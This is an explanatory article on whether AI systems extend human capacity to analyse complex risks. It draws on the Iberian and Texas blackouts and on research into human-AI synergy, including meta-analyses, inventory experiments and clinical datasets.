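# Whether AI systems can extend human capacity for analysing complex risks

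## What makes some risks too complex to analyse unaided?

A complex risk is a possible harm that arises from many interacting causes, so studying each cause alone does not reveal it. Examples include large power failures, financial crises and many industrial accidents. Engineers and forecasters have long studied such risks with simulations, checklists and panels of experts. Some now also use language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions and carry out tasks in words or code. Experiments are needed to determine how much these systems add to human analysis, and the answer depends heavily on what counts as success.

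### The blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's electricity transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, whose investigation lasted until March 2026. They found no single root cause. Their report, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), is mostly about voltage. Some grid equipment holds voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which is energy that moves back and forth without doing useful work. Lightly loaded transmission lines push voltage up.

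The grid had begun to oscillate that morning. Spanish and French operators damped the swings by following their common protocol, which also raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. Operators had to switch Spain's shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, by hand. They had disconnected some of them during the oscillations, when voltage was low, and at 12:32 only about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was back in use. Many wind and solar plants ran in a mode that did not respond to voltage, and some conventional plants gave less voltage support than the rules required.

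At 12:32:57, 355 megawatts of generation disconnected in Granada. Nineteen seconds later 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz, and a second after that 928 megawatts across five provinces. These plants had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss pushed the voltage higher, which tripped more plants. By 12:33:21 the peninsula had lost its alternating-current links to France and Morocco. Automatic systems had started cutting off customers, the standard remedy when generation falls short, but this does not lower excess voltage.

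The failure then spread to other systems. Goiana-da-Silva, Madureira-Fonseca and colleagues describe the effects in *When the lights went out* (2025), drawing on press reports and their own experience in Portuguese health institutions. Electric pumps stopped, so several hospitals lost water and the affected units could not perform haemodialysis. Dead traffic lights caused gridlock, so trucks carrying diesel to hospital generators needed police escorts. Some health units switched off their scanners to save power, and the hospital in Coimbra had to take their stroke patients. The civil protection authority needed nearly five hours to find out how much generator fuel the hospitals had.

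### What defeats the analyst

Operators had checked the grid that morning. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that, by their calculations, it was "N-1 secure", meaning it could survive the loss of any one component. Checking single failures is appealing because there are far fewer of them than combinations of failures. A system of 20 components has 20 possible single failures, 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. If each component can either work or fail, the system has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible states. An analyst who spent one minute on each state, day and night, would need about two years. With 30 components, the job would take about two thousand years.

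Real systems are much bigger. When extreme cold struck Texas and its neighbours in February 2021, 1,045 generating units shut down, lost output or failed to start, according to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a joint inquiry by the US energy regulator (FERC) and the body that oversees grid reliability (NERC). If each of those units is counted as simply on or off, the number of possible combinations has 315 digits.

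Analysts don't examine every combination of failures. They discard those that look too unlikely to matter, and methods such as fault trees, which trace an accident back to the failures that could produce it, make this systematic. Analysts usually justify discarding a combination by multiplying probabilities. If two parts each fail on one day in a hundred, independently, both fail on one day in ten thousand. This calculation is wrong when the failures share a cause, as in Texas, where the same cold froze both power plants and gas wells.

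Feedback between systems can make a crisis worse. Before the 2021 blackouts, Texan gas companies had replaced gas-driven compressors with electric ones, so gas production relied on electricity while electricity generation relied on gas. The Texas Tribune's *Paperwork failures worsened Texas blackouts* (2021) reports that when the grid operator ordered power cuts to prevent a collapse, utilities unwittingly cut off gas facilities that supplied power plants. *Cascading risks* (Busby, Baker and colleagues, 2021) also concludes that feedback between the two systems deepened the crisis, which went on to disrupt drinking water treatment and medical services.

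A simplified calculation shows why the effects of feedback are hard to judge by intuition. Suppose that each megawatt lost causes a further loss of *r* megawatts, and that those losses cause more at the same rate. An initial loss of 100 megawatts then grows to 100/(1 − *r*) megawatts. If *r* is 0.5, the total is 200. If *r* is 0.9, it is 1,000, and if *r* reaches 1, the losses continue until all power is lost. A small error in estimating *r* can therefore lead an analyst to predict a loss of 1,000 megawatts when the whole system would fail.

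Often the analyst has no good figure for *r* anyway, because the data do not exist. The largest utility in west Texas had 35 gas facilities on the list of customers whose power it must not cut. By the end of the storm week it had added 168 more. Their owners had never filled in the form to be listed, and some told legislators they had not known it existed. Even afterwards, FERC and NERC could not establish how much gas infrastructure had lost power because of the deliberate cuts. In Spain, according to Digital Substation, local network companies also lacked real-time data on solar installations below one megawatt, which disconnected in large numbers during the cascade.

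Rare events also leave analysts few past cases to study. The Iberian blackout was the worst in Europe for more than 20 years and, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, "the first ever of its kind", so there was no earlier European case of collapse through excess voltage on record. A lack of past cases is weak evidence of safety, because an event with a 14 per cent chance of happening each year still has about a 5 per cent chance of not happening for 20 years in a row (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

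Even after an event happens, its consequences may take a long time to measure. Spain confirmed seven deaths from the 2025 Iberian blackout. In July 2025 García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, estimated 147 more deaths than normal in Spain over three days, with an interval from 35 fewer to 330 more. A year later Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, put the figure at 167, with an interval from 28 to 300, and detected no excess in Portugal. The two teams disagree about which age group suffered most. Over the full week, the excess in Spain can't be distinguished from normal variation, perhaps because some very frail people died only a few days earlier than they otherwise would have. Fifteen months after the blackout, the interval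 around the best estimate of the toll still spans a factor of ten, and nobody can calibrate their judgement quickly on feedback that slow and imprecise.

### Limits in the mind and in the machinery

Laboratory work suggests that people struggle with complex systems even when they see the results of their decisions during the experiment. In *How Could Future AI Help Tackle Global Complex Problems?*, Grisogono (2020) reviews a long research programme, associated with the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner, in which volunteers managed simulated worlds full of delays and side effects. Most had some early success, but the unintended consequences of their decisions later led about 90 per cent of them into catastrophic or chronic failure. They settled on an explanation too early, defended it against the evidence, and misjudged processes that build up slowly or accelerate. This pattern of errors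 is more useful than the 90 per cent figure, which should not be read as a failure rate for real crises because the experimenters had to set the difficulty near the limit of human competence to see both success and failure.

Herbert Simon, an American political scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, gave the general explanation in the 1950s. Economic theory at the time assumed that decision-makers list every option, work out the consequences of each and pick the best. Simon objected that real people lack the information, time and computing power to do so. They look at options one after another and stop at the first that is good enough, a habit he named satisficing. He called the general condition bounded rationality, meaning that people reason, often sensibly, within limits that are tight compared with the problems they face. Machines can ease these limits by holding more variables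 than working memory can and by running a feedback loop forward a thousand times, but they cannot supply missing information, such as a form that a gas company never filled in.

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, attributed the difficulty to the systems themselves. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he classified systems by two properties. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in sequences that nobody planned and that operators cannot readily see or understand. Tight coupling means that one step follows another quickly, with little time to stop and think. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department can usually wait. A dam is tightly coupled, but its workings are fairly easy to follow. A nuclear plant has both properties, and Perrow argued that serious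 accidents in such systems are "normal" because they are built into the design, though perhaps infrequent. Such systems are also hard to manage, because people on the spot need freedom to improvise when something unexpected happens, but acting quickly requires drilled responses under central control.

In Perrow's view, safety devices do not fully solve the problem, because each one adds interactions of its own. The Iberian cascade supports this view. Relays disconnected plants to protect them from high voltage, in some cases with settings that broke the rules, and the disconnections raised the voltage on the rest of the grid.

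His fatalism is easier to dispute. Researchers who studied naval aircraft carriers and air traffic control found complex, tightly coupled operations that ran for years with very few serious accidents. The 2021 Texas freeze also weakens his case. It was the fourth cold-weather event in ten years to endanger the grid in that part of the country, and investigators had recommended winter protection after the 2011 event. In the two regions where freezing was the main cause of plant outages, over 40 per cent of the plant owners and operators surveyed by FERC and NERC said they had not adopted specific recommendations. People had foreseen much of the disaster. Better analysis would have helped more with the gas loop than with the frozen pipes.

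### The hope that machines could help

J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who later funded much early computer research for the US defence department, set out the idea of a partnership between people and computers in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). Computers of the day solved problems that someone had already formulated. Licklider wanted them to help formulate problems too, and to work with people to control complex situations without depending on a rigid program. People would set the goals, propose the hypotheses and judge the results, and machines would do the routine work in between. Licklider had tracked his own working hours and reckoned that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by finding data or plotting graphs.

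Speed was the other obstacle. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* asks the reader to imagine directing a battle by formulating the problem today, spending tomorrow with a programmer and waiting until next week for 47 seconds of calculation. Licklider conceded that machines might one day do the thinking alone, and guessed that the partnership between people and computers could last anywhere from ten to five hundred years before then.

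Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute who later invented the computer mouse, went further in his 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect*. He wanted to improve the whole system made up of a person and the language, tools and methods that person has trained to use. People who kept their old working habits would lose most of the gain from a new machine. He pictured an architect at a screen who changes a design and immediately sees how the change affects the rest of the building. Engelbart hoped for faster and better solutions, and had the much bolder hope that people would come to understand situations that had been too complex for them.

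### Three standards of success

Human augmentation means that a person with AI does better than the same person without it. Synergy, which many papers call complementarity, means that the pair does better than either the person or the AI alone. A third standard comes from Engelbart's bolder hope that people with AI can analyse problems that are impossible for people alone.

Suppose a safety engineer must sort 100 possible accident sequences into dangerous and harmless ones. The engineer alone gets 60 right, the AI alone gets 80, and the two together get 75. This is augmentation, because the pair gets 15 more right than the engineer alone, but not synergy, because it gets 5 fewer than the AI alone. The engineer must have overruled the AI too often when it was right. A study that left out the AI-alone condition would show only the improvement, and a manager who cared only about accuracy would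 do better to use the AI alone. Researchers have formally worked out the conditions that determine whether a pair can outperform its better member.

The third standard is harder to test because scoring an answer requires an independently established correct answer, and these are scarce for problems that people cannot solve. The meaning of "alone" is also unclear. A person with a pencil cannot practically list a million joint states, but an ordinary laptop can do it in a moment, so a fair comparison has to give the unaided analyst ordinary software.

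Many risk judgements are probabilities, and for those researchers often use the Brier score, named after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and what happened, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who gave 80 per cent to an event that occurred and 30 per cent to one that did not scores:

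((0.8 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)²) / 2 = (0.04 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.065

Answering 50 per cent to everything earns a Brier score of 0.25. The score works well for events that happen fairly often and poorly for rare disasters. If a catastrophe has a true yearly probability of one in a thousand, a forecaster who gives that probability beats one who gives zero by an average of 0.000001 per forecast, a gap that no realistic experiment could detect.

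### Which AI the experiments tested

The AI in these comparisons has improved quickly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2023, PhD-level experts correctly answered 65 per cent of a set of hard science questions, while the best model answered 39 per cent. Within about a year, models had overtaken the experts. The review also cites an estimate that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete with a 50 per cent success rate has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that pace, it would increase 64-fold in three and a half years.

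By December 2026 the leading models work as agents, alone or in large teams. They pursue a goal over many steps, writing and running code or searching the web as they go. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, but their reliability is still uneven. Margondai and colleagues list long projects, unfamiliar problems and knowing when they are wrong among the things people still do better, though many of the scores behind that list date from 2023 to 2025 and newer models have narrowed some of those gaps.

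The date of an experiment therefore matters. Many older studies paired people with a simple classifier that produced a single label or risk score, and studies from 2023 often used a chatbot that was less knowledgeable than the experts working with it. Stronger AI should make augmentation easier to achieve, provided that people take its advice, but it may well make synergy harder, because the pair must outperform a stronger AI working alone.

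## Do people working with AI outperform either alone?

The safety engineer in the example above did better with the AI than without it, but worse than the AI would have done alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found the same average result by pooling many experiments in a meta-analysis. Most newer studies with language models have similar results, though in a few, the person and AI together outperformed either alone, even where the AI was better than the person.

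### The 2024 meta-analysis

Vaccaro and colleagues searched three research databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. An experiment qualified only if it measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together, and was reported in enough detail to work out how widely the scores varied. Of 5,126 papers, 74 described experiments that qualified. These 106 experiments produced 370 results, because many tested several designs or scored people in several ways.

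The experiments used different scales, such as accuracy or the size of an error, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to a common measure called Hedges' *g*:

*g* ≈ (average score of the pair − average score of the comparison group) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores vary, and a small correction keeps *g* from being too high in small experiments. Suppose that inspectors working alone find 60 faults on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and inspectors with AI find 66.4, with the same standard deviation. Then *g* is 0.64, and if the scores follow a bell curve, the average inspector with AI would beat about 74 per cent of those without it. A test for synergy compares people working with AI against either people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better on average.

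| Comparison | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – where people were stronger than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| – where the AI was stronger than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| – in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – in content creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

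On average, people clearly did better with AI than without it, but the two together did worse than the better of the two alone. The pair outperformed both when the person was stronger than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. These tasks made up about 85 per cent of the results. In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, they seemed to do better. Only 34 results came from creation tasks and the confidence interval includes zero, so they do not establish synergy, but the difference between the two types of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is easier to divide, since a person can supply the idea while the AI fills in the routine parts. In most of the decision tasks,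 the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then had to choose between the two answers.

Neither showing people how confident the AI was nor explaining why it gave its answer made a detectable difference on average, although many researchers had hoped these methods would improve these choices.

### Fake reviews and birds

In an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, which Vaccaro and colleagues use as an illustration, people working with AI outperformed either alone on one task but not on another. Both tasks used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was 73 per cent accurate. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone got 55 per cent right, barely better than chance, and people with the AI got 69 per cent, less than the AI alone. When classifying images of birds, people alone got 81 per cent right and people with the AI got 90 per cent.

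In both tasks, a person working with the AI could have outperformed either alone. If the person and the AI made their mistakes independently, both would be wrong on 12 per cent of the reviews (0.45 × 0.27) and 5 per cent of the birds (0.19 × 0.27). Someone who always knew which of them to believe could therefore have scored 88 per cent on the reviews and 95 per cent on the birds. These maximum scores would be lower if their errors were correlated, meaning that they tended to err on the same cases. The people classifying birds got most of the available gain, while the people judging reviews got none.

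Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for overruling an AI that usually can. This hypothesis fits the results, but the meta-analysis did not test it directly.

### Limits of the pooled evidence

Successful experiments may be easier to publish than failures. If so, published small experiments tend to show larger effects than big ones, because small experiments with disappointing results go unpublished. Vaccaro and colleagues found this pattern when comparing human-AI teams with people alone, so the true benefit is probably smaller than 0.64. They did not find it when comparing teams with their better member alone, and a preference for publishing successes could hardly explain the average loss in that comparison.

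Nearly 98 per cent of the variation in the synergy results came from differences between the experiments rather than sampling error, so the average is a poor guide to any particular use of AI.

In over 95 per cent of the systems, the AI gave input and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (0.22), but it was based on only four results, and the interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87.

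Most of the AI systems were simple by current standards, which may partly explain the loss. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

Two other gaps matter especially for complex risks. Every experiment in the meta-analysis had to score people alone and the AI alone, so it leaves out tasks that neither can do without the other and cannot test Engelbart's bolder hope. Average accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. Vaccaro and colleagues note that in fields such as radiology, it may be worth keeping a person involved who prevents a few disastrous errors, even if average accuracy falls somewhat. An analyst sorting accident sequences might likewise accept ten false alarms to avoid missing one catastrophe.

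In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that the experiments gave people too little chance to learn. They re-examined the same 74 papers and found that a typical experiment was a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions in which people learned the correct answer after each case. When people received explanations from the AI but no such feedback, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). When they received both, the pair tended to do better than either alone (*g* = 0.30), though this estimate rests on 24 results and its interval includes zero.

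An AI's explanations may help only people who can find out how often its reasoning leads to wrong answers. But none of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between them could explain this pattern. Even if feedback helps, it works best when it is prompt and accurate, and feedback on complex risks such as the Iberian blackout is often late and inaccurate.

### Has generative AI changed the result?

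The same three researchers have since automated their method in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and will keep doing so as new studies appear. Unlike their earlier analysis, this one includes only experiments with generative AI, meaning systems such as language models that produce text or images. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from the earlier analysis.

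People again did better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.53), but people and AI together again did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). The apparent deterioration since 2024 may be due to chance, because the intervals overlap and the two analyses cover different tasks. Removing eight unusual experiments reduced the loss to −0.20.

Testing for synergy requires a score for the AI alone, but only 171 of the 1,955 results, from 54 experiments, include one.

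*AutoAnalysis* also suggests what may help people and AI work better together. Pairs did better on both measures when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, unlike in 2024. These comparisons are between experiments that differed in many other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat them as ideas for future trials. The automation could also add errors. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and an AI model from a different company checked further samples and found no wrong averages or sample sizes, but 30 papers is a small sample from which to judge the rest.

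Reviews of particular fields have found similar results. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found small but consistent gains in creative output when people worked with generative AI. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians working with a language model did not always outperform the model alone.

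People working with AI can perform well below the AI alone. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2024 medical trial by Goh and colleagues in which doctors who could consult GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, earned a median score of 76 per cent for diagnostic reasoning. Doctors without it earned 74 per cent, and GPT-4 alone earned 92 per cent. Using GPT-4 could have raised the doctors' scores by 18 points, but they gained only two, a difference that could easily be chance.

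Riedl and Weidmann (2026) reported a more hopeful result in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*. They analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People got 55.5 per cent right alone and GPT-4o got 71 per cent, but people working with GPT-4o outscored both. People also did better with a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, than alone, even though it got only 39 per cent right by itself.

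Copying cannot fully explain these gains, because people improved even on questions that the AI could not solve alone. Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received an AI's advice and an explanation but could not reply. They did worse than people without advice on every question the AI got wrong. Conversation may let people test an answer before accepting it. But the doctors could also question GPT-4, so conversation alone does not guarantee synergy.

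Some people also seem to be better at working with AI than others. In Riedl and Weidmann's data, this skill was only moderately related to skill at solving the problems alone. An organisation that picks its best unaided analysts to work with AI may therefore overlook some people who would do it best.

### Ordering stock with a language model

An experiment on stock control comes closer to the conditions of risk analysis, because decisions had delayed consequences and circumstances could change without warning. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked 69 participants in a classroom to manage a shop's supply of one product. In each period, participants chose how much to order before they knew the demand. Unsold stock cost money, and sales missed because the shelf was empty could not be made up later. Deliveries took time, and some never arrived.

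Each participant tried three arrangements, on different products in random sequence. A standard formula estimated demand from past sales and recommended an order. In one arrangement, participants saw only this recommendation and then placed the order. In another, a language model read the formula's output along with information such as the product description and the date, then gave its own recommendation and reasons, and participants again placed the order. In the third, the model placed the orders and participants could give it strategic guidance every four periods.

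| Who decided | Profit score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Language model with the formula, no person | 0.482 |
| Person with the formula | 0.466 |
| Person with the formula and the language model's advice | 0.534 |
| Language model with a person's occasional guidance | 0.464 |

People who received the model's advice and made the final decision themselves beat both other groups and the model alone. The model alone scored slightly higher than people who had only the formula. This is synergy against a demanding comparison, because the people without a language model still had good conventional software. The result also depended on how people and the model worked together, since people who could only occasionally steer the model did no better than the model alone.

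The formula, the language model and people each seem to have helped with different problems. In simulations without people, the formula worked well when conditions were stable. The language model was better at detecting sudden shifts in demand and used the fact that swimwear sells in summer, but it sometimes treated noise as a shift. People stepped in when the model got the situation wrong, for example when it failed to detect that an order had been lost. Baek and colleagues ran those simulations on small, fast models. A stronger model might have detected the lost orders itself, leaving people with less to add.

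People working with AI can achieve synergy on average even if no individual does. Suppose the AI scores 60, half of the people score 40 alone and the other half score 80. People alone then average 60, the same as the AI. If the weaker half copy the AI and the stronger half ignore it, the pairs score 60 and 80, an average of 70. That is higher than the average for the AI or people alone, but no pair has outscored its better member. A manager who knew which people were stronger than the AI could get the same result by letting them work alone and giving everyone else's work to the AI.

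A person shows synergy when their score with AI beats both the AI's score alone and their own unaided score. Baek and colleagues could not observe this directly, because nobody managed the same product both with and without the model. They proved that comparing the two groups still gives a minimum for the share of people who show synergy. For example, if the AI alone scores 48, and 20 per cent of people score above 50 without it and 60 per cent do with it, then at least 40 per cent must score above 50 only with the AI, beating both the AI and their own unaided score. In the classroom data, the minimum was between 30 and 60 per cent of people, depending on the product.

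### The dispute over synergy as a standard

Vaccaro and colleagues defend synergy as the standard because, if a person and an AI together don't outperform each of them alone, the better of the two could be used instead. They accept the lower standard of augmentation where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) also aim for synergy. According to Carnegie Mellon University, their framework treats reasoning, memory and attention as work that people and AI can share, and is meant to divide that work in ways that use the strengths of both.

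Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, think people give too much weight to synergy, meaning that a person and an AI together outperform either alone. They say the standard lacks a clear theoretical basis, and they also raise practical objections. Synergy can be measured only after the correct answers are known, so a doctor cannot use it to decide whether to trust the AI about a current patient. It is also relative to how well each performs alone. A pair that is right 45 per cent of the time achieves synergy if the person alone is right 40 per cent of the time and the AI 42 per cent, but nobody should rely on that pair. And a yes-or-no test leaves out how large the gain is and how much time, training and attention it takes.

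Their alternative comes from reliabilism, the philosophical theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. On this view, past synergy is one piece of evidence that a particular way of combining people and AI is reliable. Other evidence includes whether the results hold up after the AI is updated, whether the task measures what matters, and whether the people involved are competent and accountable. This evidence is meant to help those who must live with the decision, such as a patient or a regulator, judge when it is reasonable to accept it.

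This is a better question for risk analysis, but it gives synergy a smaller role than Ferrario and colleagues suggest. A pair that is right 98 per cent of the time is highly reliable even if the AI alone is right 99 per cent of the time. Synergy is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. It indicates whether the person's involvement improves the result. An organisation needs to know how reliable an analysis is when deciding whether to act on it, and whether there is synergy when deciding who should produce it. Assessing either requires known outcomes.

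### When AI becomes the stronger partner

If human-AI pairs gain where people are stronger and lose where the AI is stronger, more of the gains should turn into losses as AI improves. Nielsen (2025) draws this conclusion in *When Humans Add Negative Value* and expects the scope for human involvement to shrink. He wants people to set strategy and let superior AI systems work without interference. Margondai and colleagues would also move people out of routine production, but would have them specify the task, handle exceptions and verify the results.

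Arithmetic supports part of this argument. Suppose a person reviews an AI's yes-or-no answers and catches half of its mistakes. If the AI is right 70 per cent of the time, this adds 15 percentage points to the pair's accuracy, and the pair outperforms the AI alone as long as the person wrongly overrules fewer than about 21 per cent of the correct answers. A more accurate AI needs a more selective reviewer. If the AI is right 95 per cent of the time, catching half of its mistakes adds only 2.5 points, and the pair does worse than the AI alone if the person wrongly overrules more than about 2.6 per cent of the correct answers.

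This pattern has exceptions. GPT-4o was stronger than the people in Riedl and Weidmann's data, and the language model slightly outscored people with the formula in the stock experiment, yet both pairs achieved synergy. *AutoAnalysis* found that people improved more over working alone when the AI was the stronger partner, as expected, since even someone who copies every answer benefits from a better AI. Whether the pair also beats the AI depends on how it settles disagreements. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) formally proves that synergy requires the pair to settle them in favour of whichever partner is right.

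The pattern also applies to tasks, and analysing a complex risk involves many. Listing the ways a power grid could fail is closer to content creation, where the evidence for combining people and AI is more encouraging. Deciding which of those failures is most likely is a decision task, where pairs have usually done worse than the better partner alone. An organisation could use a different arrangement for each task, but to choose well it would need to know whether its analysts or its AI are better at it. Researchers could measure this for fake reviews and birds by counting correct answers, but they have no outcomes to count for a kind of blackout that has never happened.

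## Under what conditions can the pair beat its better member?

Whether a pair beats its better member depends on how it settles disagreements, and researchers have worked out exactly how often it must settle them correctly. Other recent theory helps explain why most of the pairs that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed fell short. People and AI make many of the same mistakes, and when they disagree, it is rarely clear which of them to believe.

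### Who corrects whom

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, by Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, deals with yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a scan shows a lesion. A person answers alone, sees the AI's answer and then makes a final decision. Each of these three answers can be right or wrong, which gives eight patterns.

The table shows the patterns for two imaginary analysts who each classify the same 1,000 accident sequences as dangerous or harmless. Working alone, each analyst gets 800 right and the AI gets 850. The analysts differ only in what they do when the AI disagrees with them.

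| Person alone | AI | Final decision | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 700 | 700 |
| right | right | wrong | 0 | 0 |
| right | wrong | right | 70 | 60 |
| right | wrong | wrong | 30 | 40 |
| wrong | right | right | 100 | 80 |
| wrong | right | wrong | 50 | 70 |
| wrong | wrong | right | 0 | 0 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 50 | 50 |
| | | **Final decisions right** | **870** | **840** |

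Campagner and colleagues define two conditions. Human correction holds if the person is usually right when the final decision sides with the person against the AI. Analyst A meets this condition, with 70 right and 50 wrong, but analyst B does not, with 60 right and 70 wrong. Algorithmic correction holds if the AI is usually right when the final decision sides with the AI against the person. Both analysts meet this condition, with the AI right in 100 cases and wrong in 30 for analyst A, and right in 80 and wrong in 40 for analyst B.

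If the final decision follows the person and the AI whenever they agree, the pair achieves synergy exactly when both conditions hold. This follows from counting correct cases. Compared with the AI alone, the pair gets one more case right each time the person rightly overrules the AI, and one fewer each time the person wrongly overrules it. Analyst A therefore ends up with 850 + 70 − 50 = 870, and analyst B with 850 + 60 − 70 = 840. Starting from the person's own score, adding the cases where they rightly defer to the AI and subtracting those where they wrongly defer gives the same totals: 800 + 100 − 30 = 870 and 800 + 80 − 40 = 840. Analyst B does better with the AI than alone, but still worse than the AI alone.

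Analyst B failed to beat the AI despite relying on it appropriately. Campagner and colleagues define appropriate reliance as usually following the AI when it is right and usually rejecting it when it is wrong. Analyst B followed the AI in 80 of the 150 cases where only the AI was right, and held firm in 60 of the 100 where only analyst B was right. This was not enough because the first kind of case was 1.5 times as common as the second. To beat this AI, an analyst must be more than 1.5 times as likely to keep a right answer as to keep a wrong one. Analyst A was 2.1 times as likely (70 per cent against 33), and analyst B was 1.3 times as likely (60 per cent against 47).

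The theorem holds however people reason and whether or not their errors resemble the AI's. Like average accuracy, it counts all mistakes equally, but an organisation can weight mistakes by how serious they are and do the same subtraction. The calculation also requires a correct answer for every case, which is harder to obtain.

### Seven clinical datasets and the "dominance trap"

Campagner and colleagues applied their conditions to seven datasets in which clinicians made a diagnosis alone, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. Five used a simulated AI. The two percentages on the right of this table, calculated from the published counts, show how often clinicians kept their own answer when the AI disagreed.

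| Task | Clinician alone | AI alone | Final decision | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 91% | 84% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 86% | 59% |
| Bleeding risk (endoscopy) | 73% | 83% | 78% | 85% | 63% |
| Small-bowel lesions (endoscopy) | 78% | 81% | 80% | 85% | 66% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 90% | 19% |
| Ulcerative colitis (endoscopy) | 83% | 80% | 84% | 78% | 66% |
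| Colorectal lesions (endoscopy) | 77% | 73% | 80% | 64% | 23% |

The pairs achieved synergy in three of the seven datasets: spinal X-rays, ulcerative colitis and colorectal lesions. In all three, clinicians alone were at least as accurate as the AI. In the other four, the AI was stronger and human correction failed every time, although algorithmic correction held in all seven. Campagner and colleagues call this pattern a "dominance trap". They attribute it to people relying on a strong AI and no longer correcting its mistakes.

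The counts do not fit that explanation well. In the four failures, clinicians who were right and faced a wrong AI kept their answer at least 85 per cent of the time, so they rarely deferred to it. They failed because they also kept most of their wrong answers. On the knee scans, only the AI was right in 284 cases, and the radiologists kept their wrong answer in 238 of them.

Comparing two of the endoscopy tasks suggests a simpler explanation. Clinicians judging small-bowel lesions kept their wrong answers about as often as those judging ulcerative colitis, and kept their right answers more often. Yet only the colitis group achieved synergy. The difference was in the AI. On small-bowel lesions, only the AI was right in 534 cases and only the clinicians were right in 397. On colitis, only the AI was right in 519 cases and only the clinicians were right in 635. This matches the earlier arithmetic,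 in which a more accurate AI needs a more selective reviewer. Some clinicians may also become complacent, but these data show little sign of it.

The X-ray study had the largest gain in the table, about 9 percentage points over the clinicians alone, even though its orthopaedists sometimes rejected an answer on which they and the AI had agreed. They were right to do so in 10 cases and wrong in 16. Campagner and colleagues proved a more general theorem for such cases, which requires the net gain from settling disagreements to exceed the net loss from overturning agreements. The study included only 288 decisions by seven orthopaedists, which is limited evidence for a gain this large.

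### How many mistakes do people and AI share?

Good judgement about disagreements can help only if the person and the AI disagree often enough. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, trace the potential for synergy to differences in the information a person and an AI have and in what they can do with it. An engineer who has walked round a substation may know about a badly set relay that isn't in any document. An AI with the same grid data as the engineer may be able to work through far more combinations of failures.

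As with the fake reviews and the birds, a pair's best possible score falls when both partners err on the same cases. Error correlation measures this overlap, and is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. For the imaginary analysts and their AI, the maximum would be 970 at a correlation of 0. In the data above, the correlation is about 0.14 and the maximum is 950. At a correlation of 0.41, the maximum is about 911. If the person also makes all 150 of the AI's mistakes, the maximum is 850, and the pair cannot beat the AI however well it settles disagreements.

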